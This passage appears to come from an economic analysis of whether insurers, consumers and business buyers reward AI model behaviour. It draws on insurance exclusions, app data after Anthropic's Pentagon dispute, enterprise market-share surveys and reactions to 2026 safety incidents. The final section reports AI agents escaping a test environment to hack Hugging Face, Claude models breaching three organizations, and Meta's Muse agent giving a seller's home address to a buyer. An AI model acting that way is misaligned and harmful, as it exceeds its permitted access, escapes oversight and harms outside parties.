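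An underwriter (the person who decides what to insure and at what price) needs many tests to tell two models apart when one fails half as often as the other. In 10,000 simulated requests, the expected counts would be one failure from the worse model and half a failure from the better one, a difference too small to justify a discount. In 500,000 requests, the expected counts would be 50 and 25, a gap large enough to justify one. Software can run that many tests, but the results predict claims only if the simulated requests resemble real ones.

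Insurers face another problem when many customers use the same model, because their losses can happen together. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the companies use the same model and would all be harmed by one faulty update, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, even though the average is still $10 million.

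### Exclusions and new policies

So far, many insurers have excluded AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI.

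Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number of records as "in force", but a filing shows only that an insurer plans to use the wording, not how many customers' policies contain it. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

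A blanket insurance exclusion for AI applies equally to the best and worst models, so it doesn't directly reward developers for making better ones. It could still encourage better models indirectly, because a firm that has to pay for its model's errors itself has more reason to buy one that makes fewer. But this only works if the firm knows about the exclusion, and Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most of their clients hadn't checked.

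The new AI insurance policies are a more promising test of behavior. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base them on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, which both have links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, specialize in AI risks. But Testudo's chief executive said the billions of dollars of coverage that the largest AI companies want doesn't exist.

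The policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion would apply to every large language model.

To charge less for a better-behaved model, an underwriter would need to know:

- how many tasks the agent performed, as well as how many went wrong;
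- which errors people caught before they did any damage;
- what each loss cost, and who bore it;
- which version of the model was running, with what instructions, filters and permissions;
- how many other customers depended on the same model.

Little claims history exists for AI models yet, and new models quickly make it outdated. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience partly substitute for it, but nobody seems to have shown that a lower hallucination rate leads to fewer insurance claims. No insurer seems to have published premiums that vary with a model's honesty or restraint.

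Even an underwriter with perfect data would price only the losses that the policy covers. Liability insurance pays when someone makes a successful claim against the policyholder, so a clinic's premium would not reflect the harm from diagnostic errors that never lead to a claim.

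## What customers did after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Buyers have little evidence about how models behave, but they can easily see how AI companies act in public. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions, and the government cut the company off. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In the following days, many people deleted ChatGPT or downloaded Claude.

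This was a natural experiment, a change that nobody staged for research but that was sudden enough for its effects to be visible. Nothing suggests that either company's models got better or worse that weekend, so the rush to Claude was probably a response to news about the companies.

### The refusal and the court cases

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement, Anthropic called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that current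 models aren't reliable enough for them.

On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that OpenAI's agreement followed hours later.

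Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI, according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* adds that Lin accepted the Pentagon's right to choose its supplier.

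A panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 under the other law. Both rulings can stand. The California injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

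The two courts disagreed about what the government had punished. Lin thought it was Anthropic's criticism, which has nothing to do with how Claude behaves. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as "manipulating" the product. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If the majority is right, a very large customer dropped Claude partly because Anthropic had trained it to refuse certain tasks.

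### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the company's self-reported run-rate (recent revenue projected over a full year), which was $14 billion in mid-February and had passed $47 billion by May. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4% of the February figure and 0.4% of the May one.

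Losses among other customers could be much larger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, published on October 26, that whatever the courts decide, the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic also estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has awarded damages, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Since 1% of $47 billion is $470 million, most of the loss would have to come from private customers or future contracts.

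Anthropic sounded much less worried in March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of them because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had good reason to reassure them, whereas a company selling shares is motivated to list whatever might go wrong. Neither statement gives the number of customers who left. Some contractors probably left, since the Pentagon asked them to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products.

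The Pentagon took months to move off Anthropic's models. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). By September it was about to move the last classified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Yet Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos, in sensitive settings. Officials apparently still wanted the most capable models, even from a company they had called a security risk.

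### Five days of app data

People angry with OpenAI spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X and posted guides to moving to Claude. A campaign called QuitGPT made the same appeal. Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, measured some of the response. The table shows changes from the previous day, as reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

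| Measure | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT, US downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT, US uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| Claude, US daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT, US daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude, in-app subscription revenue | +28% | +25% | – |

Claude's downloads jumped on Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was already public, but OpenAI did not announce its deal until late that day. ChatGPT's downloads still grew on Friday and fell on Saturday. The timing suggests that Anthropic gained downloads because of its refusal and that OpenAI separately lost them because of its deal. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved, rose 9% over the same two days, far less than Claude's.

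The 295% figure means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, which could still be a small share of its users. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level. Sensor Tower did not publish that level, but if one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would add eight uninstalls per 1,000 users, or 0.8%.

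Usage figures also suggest that ChatGPT's loss was small. Its daily US users were down only 2% on the previous week, so much of the weekend's fall was probably the usual weekend dip. On Monday, March 2, daily users worldwide rose by 3% for ChatGPT and 10% for Claude. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, and if their daily users were in the same ratio, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many users that day as Claude.

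The same ratio made the episode far more important to Anthropic than to OpenAI. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. Claude's in-app revenue is the best sign of commitment in the table, because these customers paid. It rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, reaching 1.6 times Thursday's level. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on Saturday, but they are weaker evidence of commitment because posting a review is free.

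Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But it had already been climbing for a month. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on January 28. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it was 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and in the top ten afterwards. Sensor Tower's figures imply that it was below the top ten on February 22, but in both accounts most of its rise came before OpenAI's deal. Anthropic had also recently made it easier to move another assistant's saved memories to Claude.

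Sensor Tower's figures stop on March 3. Nobody seems to have published data tracking the people who switched, so we can't tell how many had reinstalled ChatGPT a month later, or how many were still paying for Claude in the autumn. A person can also delete an app in protest and keep using the website.

### Whether businesses followed

Anthropic's revenue grew faster after the dispute. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion on February 12, growing roughly 36% a month. It then grew roughly 54% a month and had passed $30 billion by April 6. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about $24 billion by then.

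Most of that extra $6 billion can't have come from people who switched apps. At $20 a month, that much annual revenue would require 25 million new subscribers. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, as it did in late 2025, an app with one-sixtieth of its audience would have only about 13 million, including those who don't pay. Most of the extra revenue must have come from businesses or software developers, who may have had other reasons to buy.

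Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* suggested that the dispute had influenced businesses too. Among companies that use Ramp's payment services, the share paying Anthropic rose 4.9 percentage points in February to 24.4%, its largest monthly gain up to then. OpenAI's share fell 1.5 points, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. When businesses buying AI for the first time chose between the two companies, they picked Anthropic about 70% of the time.

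Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, doubted that performance alone could explain this. He considered the two companies' coding agents roughly comparable, and OpenAI's was cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. He wondered whether Claude had become cool. After the backlash against OpenAI, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz both announced that they were using Claude. Kharazian compared the choice to the blue and green message bubbles on iPhones, which show whether the other person also has an iPhone. If the comparison holds, companies were choosing Claude partly for what it signaled about them.

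The dates don't fit this explanation well. The government's order and OpenAI's deal came on Friday, February 27, one day before the month ended. For those last two days to account for half of Anthropic's gain, businesses would have had to sign up about 13 times as fast as they did during the rest of the month, which is unlikely because few companies buy software on a Friday night. Earlier news about the negotiations may have helped a little, but Anthropic's share had already risen from about 4% a year before to 19.5% in January.

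A boycott would more likely have produced a jump in March, the first full month after the deal, that faded from April. Ramp's later reports showed Anthropic still gaining business customers in April, when it overtook OpenAI, and in August. Growth that began a year before the dispute and continued for months afterwards probably had a longer-lasting cause, such as the quality of Claude's coding. The identity explanation could still be partly right, since a reputation for being fashionable can outlast the news that created it. But Kharazian offered it tentatively, and his examples were a singer and a senator rather than companies choosing software.

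### What customers rewarded

The new Claude users had learned something about Anthropic's politics and principles, but nothing new about whether Claude invents facts, flatters its users or exceeds its permissions. Customers can easily reward a public stance because they can judge it from a headline before buying.

Customers couldn't check even the stance in much detail. Altman claimed that OpenAI's agreement contained the core safeguards Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Users couldn't tell from the app whether he was right. If he was, they punished OpenAI for terms much like the ones they admired Anthropic for defending. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions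 about AI readiness*.

Amodei's point that advanced models make too many mistakes to control autonomous weapons was the part of the dispute most closely related to model behavior. He was publicly admitting a weakness in his own product, and customers might want to encourage that kind of honesty. But he was describing advanced models in general, so his admission gave no reason to think Claude was more reliable than ChatGPT. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, agreed with him about the models but blamed Anthropic for much of the hype that had persuaded the military otherwise.

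Trump had also called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some people may have downloaded Claude mainly to oppose him. Sensor Tower or a similar firm could test this by comparing uninstalls in places that voted for and against Trump. If nearly all the switching happened in places that voted against him, partisanship would explain it better than concern about AI safety. An even spread would mean that more people probably cared about the surveillance and weapons themselves.

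People seem willing to reward a refusal that protects others when they are not the ones refused. None of the people who moved to Claude that weekend had asked it to run a surveillance program, so the restrictions did not affect them. The Pentagon, which Anthropic had refused, went to a competitor, much as some chatbot users stop writing after a refusal.

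## Whether a safety reputation explains Anthropic's business market share

Anthropic had been gaining business customers for at least a year before its dispute with the Pentagon. It has long presented itself as focused on AI safety, so its growth could mean that businesses pay for alignment, or at least for a reputation for it. But several other explanations are plausible, and analysts disagree about how large Anthropic's share is.

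### Why the measures disagree

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models and OpenAI 27%. Seven weeks later, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56%. In each survey, the top company was one that the surveying firm had invested in. Tully and his co-authors work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and Wang works for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI.

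Bias may have contributed, but the surveys also covered different buyers. Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, and weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications, including those of startups. It counted only use through an API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Wang and colleagues surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding startups, whose inclusion would probably have raised Anthropic's share.

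Both surveys could be right. Suppose large companies spend $60 million on models, with 56% going to OpenAI and 25% to Anthropic, and coding startups spend $40 million, with 10% going to OpenAI and 70% to Anthropic. OpenAI is far ahead among the large companies, but Anthropic earns more overall, $43 million to OpenAI's roughly $38 million.

Ramp instead measures the share of businesses on its payment platform that pay an AI company anything in a given month. For April 2026, Ramp reported 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gave 44.8% and 40.6% for October. A firm that pays for one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions, although 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers.

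The April and October figures also come from different methods. Ramp revised its method when it published the May figures in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which put OpenAI at 39.5% and described its adoption as flat. Subtracting the monthly changes reported there gives April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have overtaken OpenAI in May, rather than in April as widely reported.

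VentureBeat's August survey covered which platforms companies mainly used to coordinate their AI agents, and the results favored OpenAI (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

| Measure | Buyers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated spending through APIs, late 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | 40% | 27% |
| Spending on models, January 2026 | 100 very large companies | – | 56% |
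| Companies using the models in their operations, January 2026 | The same 100 companies | 44% | 78% |
| Businesses that paid anything, April 2026 (old method) | US businesses, from payment records | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| Businesses that paid anything, October 2026 (new method) | US businesses, from payment records | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Main platform for agents, August 2026 | 162 companies with at least 100 employees | 11% | 33% |

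VentureBeat's ranking is the least stable of these. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, as the mix of respondents changed. The respondents volunteered, and in August they were mostly mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Many companies use Claude without building their agents on Anthropic's platform. Of the 45 companies that used the platform, only 17 made it their main one.

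Ramp's customers aren't typical either. Ramp (2025) conceded when it launched the index that businesses that choose its platform may be more inclined to adopt AI. But its figures come from payments and are published monthly, so they are the most useful for checking when Anthropic grew.

### The case for reputation

Menlo's 2024 survey seems to show that buyers care about safety. Organizations moving to a new language model most often cited "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024).

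These figures add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons, and safety may have been a minor one for many. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's gains that year to capability, saying that some businesses switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the most capable model.

Anthropic's reputation could also explain why businesses paid more for its coding agent, Claude Code, than for OpenAI's, even though, as Ramp noted, they often buy the cheaper of two similar software products.

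Businesses have not always paid a premium for Anthropic's models, however. According to Ramp (2026), they paid an average of $0.73 per million tokens for Anthropic's models in the week ending September 25 and $0.80 for OpenAI's. Four weeks later, they paid $0.61 for Anthropic's and $0.46 for OpenAI's. These averages depend on which models businesses chose, so they don't show how much more a buyer would pay for the same model with Anthropic's name on it.

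Another argument is that businesses want models they can control, and a company specializing in alignment should be good at making them. If so, buyers could learn from using Claude that it follows instructions and stays within its permissions. They would then be rewarding its behavior, and Anthropic's reputation would matter mainly for persuading them to try Claude.

### What buyers mean by safety

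The 46% figure combines "security" and "safety" in one answer, so nobody can tell how many respondents were thinking of their data and how many of the model's behavior.

Other surveys suggest that data security was a large part of it. In an Andreessen Horowitz survey, 46% of respondents preferred open-source models going into 2024. The firm's article said buyers wanted control, which it defined as the security of their own data and an understanding of why models produce certain outputs. Understanding outputs is closer to alignment, but a company can pursue both goals by running an open model on its own computers, without buying from a developer known for safety.

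By January 2026, about 80% of the companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues were comfortable using models hosted directly by the AI developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. The companies trusted the leading developers generally, including OpenAI, so this trust can't explain why Anthropic gained on OpenAI.

A supplier's reputation can still affect purchases. Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveyed 150 technical leaders that summer, attributed the stagnant share of open models partly to businesses' reluctance to use APIs from Chinese companies. But those buyers were avoiding a group of suppliers because of their location, and may never have tested how honest the models were.

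### Where Anthropic leads

If businesses bought Claude because of a reputation for safety, Anthropic should do well across many kinds of work, especially where mistakes are costly. If they bought it for its coding ability, its lead should be concentrated in programming.

Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%, and gave this as the reason for Anthropic's rise. We can work out roughly what these figures imply for everything else. Let s be the share of model spending that goes to coding. Then the two companies' shares of the remaining spending are:

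- Anthropic: (40 − 54s) / (1 − s) percent
- OpenAI: (27 − 21s) / (1 − s) percent

These are equal when s is about 0.39. If coding accounts for a larger share of spending, OpenAI leads in non-coding spending overall. At s = 0.5, for example, Anthropic has 26% of that spending and OpenAI has 33%.

Menlo did not report s, and its estimates for coding and for the whole market may not be exactly comparable. But coding is evidently a large part of what businesses buy. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

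Wang and colleagues also found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support. A safety reputation should have helped Anthropic in customer support, where a false answer about refunds can cost a company money and embarrass it. OpenAI may lead in its three areas simply because businesses adopted AI for them first, when OpenAI had little competition.

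The pattern across industries is similar. In March 2026, Ramp found Anthropic ahead in three sectors:

| Sector | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software | 63% | 54% |
| Finance | 52% | 46% |
| Professional services | 47% | 44% |

Finance is heavily regulated, so Anthropic's lead there fits the reputation explanation. But health care is also heavily regulated, and OpenAI led there and in all but three of the sectors Ramp tracked. Those three, where Anthropic led, had the highest overall use of AI. Anthropic also led among companies backed by venture capital, by 66% to 59%. Its customers look more like early adopters than unusually cautious buyers.

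Ramp said Anthropic was popular with engineers and "the 'AI guy' on your team", whose enthusiasm then brought in the rest of the company. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications began with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. No procurement department chose those products for their developers' safety policies, although some of the engineers may have cared about safety.

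Cloud distribution is a weaker explanation. Large companies often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which can save them from negotiating with a new supplier. If this were the main reason for Anthropic's success, it should have done best among very large companies, but it was well behind OpenAI there in the survey by Wang and colleagues, which counted models bought through cloud providers.

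Coding ability and alignment also overlap. An agent that reports its failed tests and doesn't change files without permission is more useful to programmers. Some of Anthropic's lead in coding may be a reward for alignment. But programmers would have discovered those qualities by using the agent, rather than through Anthropic's safety reputation, and we can't use Menlo's market shares to separate the effect of those qualities from that of the ability to write correct code.

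### When the gains came

If new models caused Anthropic's growth, the growth should follow their release. Menlo Ventures traced the growth to the releases of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024, Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and Claude 4 and Claude Code in May 2025. Businesses adopted new versions quickly, with 45% of Anthropic's users on Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of Claude 4's release.

However, most of them were existing customers upgrading. Only 11% of the buyers Menlo surveyed had changed suppliers during the year, while 66% had upgraded without switching. The speed of the upgrades shows that customers wanted the latest model, but not why they first chose Anthropic.

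In Ramp's data, Anthropic's gains partly coincide with its model releases. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.6 percentage points to 7% in March 2025, the month after Sonnet 3.7 came out. No monthly gain from then until October reached 2.1 points, so the Claude 4 release had no comparable effect.

The next table shows Anthropic's growth up to the change of method, based on that report, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* and the later monthly reports. The last column gives each month's gain as a percentage of the previous month's figure.

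| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Gain in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 2.1 | 17% |
| November 2025 | 15.1% | 0.8 | 6% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 1.6 | 11% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 17% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 4.9 | 25% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 6.3 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 3.8 | 12% |

Anthropic's market share gained the most percentage points in March, and growth then slowed, as we would expect from a boycott of OpenAI. But growth had been accelerating since December, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Relative to its size the month before, the share also grew no faster in March than in February, which was almost over when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal.

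If Anthropic's growth had fallen back to January's 17% in March, its market share would have reached about 28.5%, two points below the actual figure. The dispute may have accounted for that difference. If February's pace would have continued anyway, the dispute added nothing. Ramp interpreted the March figures as a sign that businesses were not deterred by the government's designation of Anthropic as a security risk, so some may have bought Claude despite the news.

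Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows that growth kept slowing under the revised method, from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June. In August it was 0.3 points. The effect of the dispute may have been fading, but Anthropic also had fewer businesses left that already bought AI and had not yet tried Claude.

### Whether customers left OpenAI

Ramp found that about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI in January 2026, and that OpenAI wasn't losing customers any faster than Anthropic. If businesses had chosen Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI, more of them should have stopped paying OpenAI. Instead, they were mostly adding a second supplier, perhaps because their engineers preferred one model and their sales staff the other.

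This had begun to change by the spring. In January, about 16% of all businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, 4% paid only Anthropic and 20% paid only OpenAI. If the 52% overlap between the two companies' customers that Ramp reported in May also applies to April, the April figures were about 23%, 12% and 10%.

So the share of businesses that paid only Anthropic roughly tripled in three months. Some may have dropped OpenAI on principle. Others may have been new to AI or decided that one coding agent was enough. According to the May report, 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. The report listed policy stances, product updates and billing changes as reasons customers turn against OpenAI or Anthropic, but did not include the number who had switched for each reason.

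### When a product gets worse or a rival improves

Anthropic gained customers in April despite the problems with Claude that Ramp described, although it grew half as fast as in March. Loyalty based on reputation could explain why businesses stayed when quality fell, but they may also have had annual contracts, expected Anthropic to fix the problems soon, or still found Claude better than the alternatives.

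The number of paying businesses is a poor test of this, because a dissatisfied firm can move most of its work elsewhere and keep a few Claude subscriptions. Spending should respond faster. Spending on OpenAI's models at OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, for the first time since February 2024. Marshall reported that Astra also overtook Claude Fable in Ramp's data on business spending that month. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

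Anthropic soon recovered some of the lost spending. Its share of token spending in Ramp's sample rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% four weeks later. That rise overstates any return of customers, because Anthropic's share of the tokens themselves rose by only 3.7 points. Much of the change in spending came from a 42% fall in the average price businesses paid OpenAI. The sample is also small and not representative, so a few heavy users could have shifted the results.

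These swings suggest that businesses readily shift spending when a rival releases a strong model. A reputation for safety might keep Claude on a company's list of suppliers without determining which model the company uses for most of its work.

After the Grok scandal, few people would buy models from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for a reputation for safety. Yet 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 points in a month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian compared SpaceXAI's path to Anthropic's because SpaceXAI had built a strong coding product and followed it with a popular general-purpose agent.

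If SpaceXAI continues to grow like this, it will show that a developer can win many businesses without a safety reputation, though it might have grown faster with a better one. In Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*, Kharazian attributed Anthropic's rise to its coding model, Claude Code and Cowork (its agent for general office work). He saw the popularity Anthropic gained from opposing the Trump administration as an additional advantage, one that SpaceXAI would probably lack. In March, he had suggested a larger role for reputation when he wondered whether being cool protected Anthropic from competition.

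### Evidence that would settle it

Coding ability is the explanation for Anthropic's market share that fits the evidence best. It explains which tasks and industries Anthropic leads in, and why a strong rival model could take spending from the company so quickly. A safety reputation may have added a few percentage points of market share in the spring of 2026 and helped Anthropic keep customers through its technical problems, but the market figures can't separate its effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

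A conjoint study could measure how much business buyers value safety. In this kind of study, buyers choose repeatedly between made-up products that differ in several features, and researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choice. Each product description could include a price, a coding score, a hallucination rate and how often the agent exceeded its permissions in tests. Suppose two products have the same coding score and hallucination rate, but one costs 15% more and its agent exceeds its permissions half as often. If buyers split evenly between the two, they value that improvement at about 15% of the lower price.

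The researchers could add the developer's name to some of the offers. If buyers chose an offer more often when it carried Anthropic's name than when an otherwise identical offer did not, that would show they value the name. Telling a random half of the buyers about Anthropic's safety policies beforehand would help show whether safety was the reason. But the choices would be hypothetical, and the buyers would have test results they seldom see in real life.

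Records of real sales would avoid both problems. Software companies often keep win-loss records, in which sales staff note why a customer accepted or rejected an offer. The most informative cases would be those where Claude and a rival cost about the same and did equally well in the customer's own tests. If Anthropic won far more than half of these sales, something other than measured performance or price must have helped it. The records would also need separate entries for data security, the model's behavior and the company's public conduct, since a single entry for "safety" would repeat the problem with Menlo's 46%.

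## How buyers and investors responded to the safety incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Customers seldom hear about alignment failures this serious, so the months that followed are a chance to see whether the market penalizes companies for them.

### What the developers disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

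The New Republic describes reports of a later case involving Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September. Muse reportedly accepted a low offer for something a man was selling on Facebook Marketplace, then gave the buyer the seller's home address without telling the seller. Muse had topped Apple's App Store within days of its launch, but people can download an app long before they hear about such a failure.

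In the July cases, most of the harm fell on outsiders. A firm that used Claude to write code lost nothing when Claude breached someone else's network in a test. Customers also had a reason not to blame the model. According to a list of criticisms that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, but a buyer who believed it would have expected Claude to behave properly in a normal setting.

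### Sales after the disclosures

The safety announcements came in the middle of a busy period for both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Safety announcements | Products and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI admits its agents hacked Hugging Face | |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three breaches | |
| August 13 | | Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
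| September 3 | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 22 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 25 | News of a broader pause at OpenAI | |
| September 28 | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| September 29 | | Axios puts OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI both had slightly more paying businesses in October than in July, the month of the disclosures. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported that almost 44% of the businesses in Ramp's payment data paid Anthropic in July and about 40% paid OpenAI. OpenAI then began growing faster than Anthropic. By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

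Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thought OpenAI was gaining because developers liked its latest products. He suggested that Claude Fable 5 had struggled because of its cost and its strict data storage requirements. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days. If he is right, customers penalized a data policy, which is separate from price and performance, but they could read that policy before buying.

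OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for that figure. But The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors the figure was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios's sources may have confused the projection with current revenue. Revenue would have grown about 75% since mid-August if the higher figure is correct, and about 25% if the lower one is.

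Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The article's nine-month total implies that revenue rose more than 140% in the second quarter. The slowdown in growth coincided with the disclosures, but thezvi blamed it on disappointing models, the data retention rules and competition from Astra. He also noted claims that demand is lower in summer.

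### Why continued growth doesn't show indifference

A firm that wanted to leave OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would naturally have considered Anthropic, which disclosed its own breaches nine days later. If 5% of each company's customers had switched to the other in protest, their market shares would hardly have changed.

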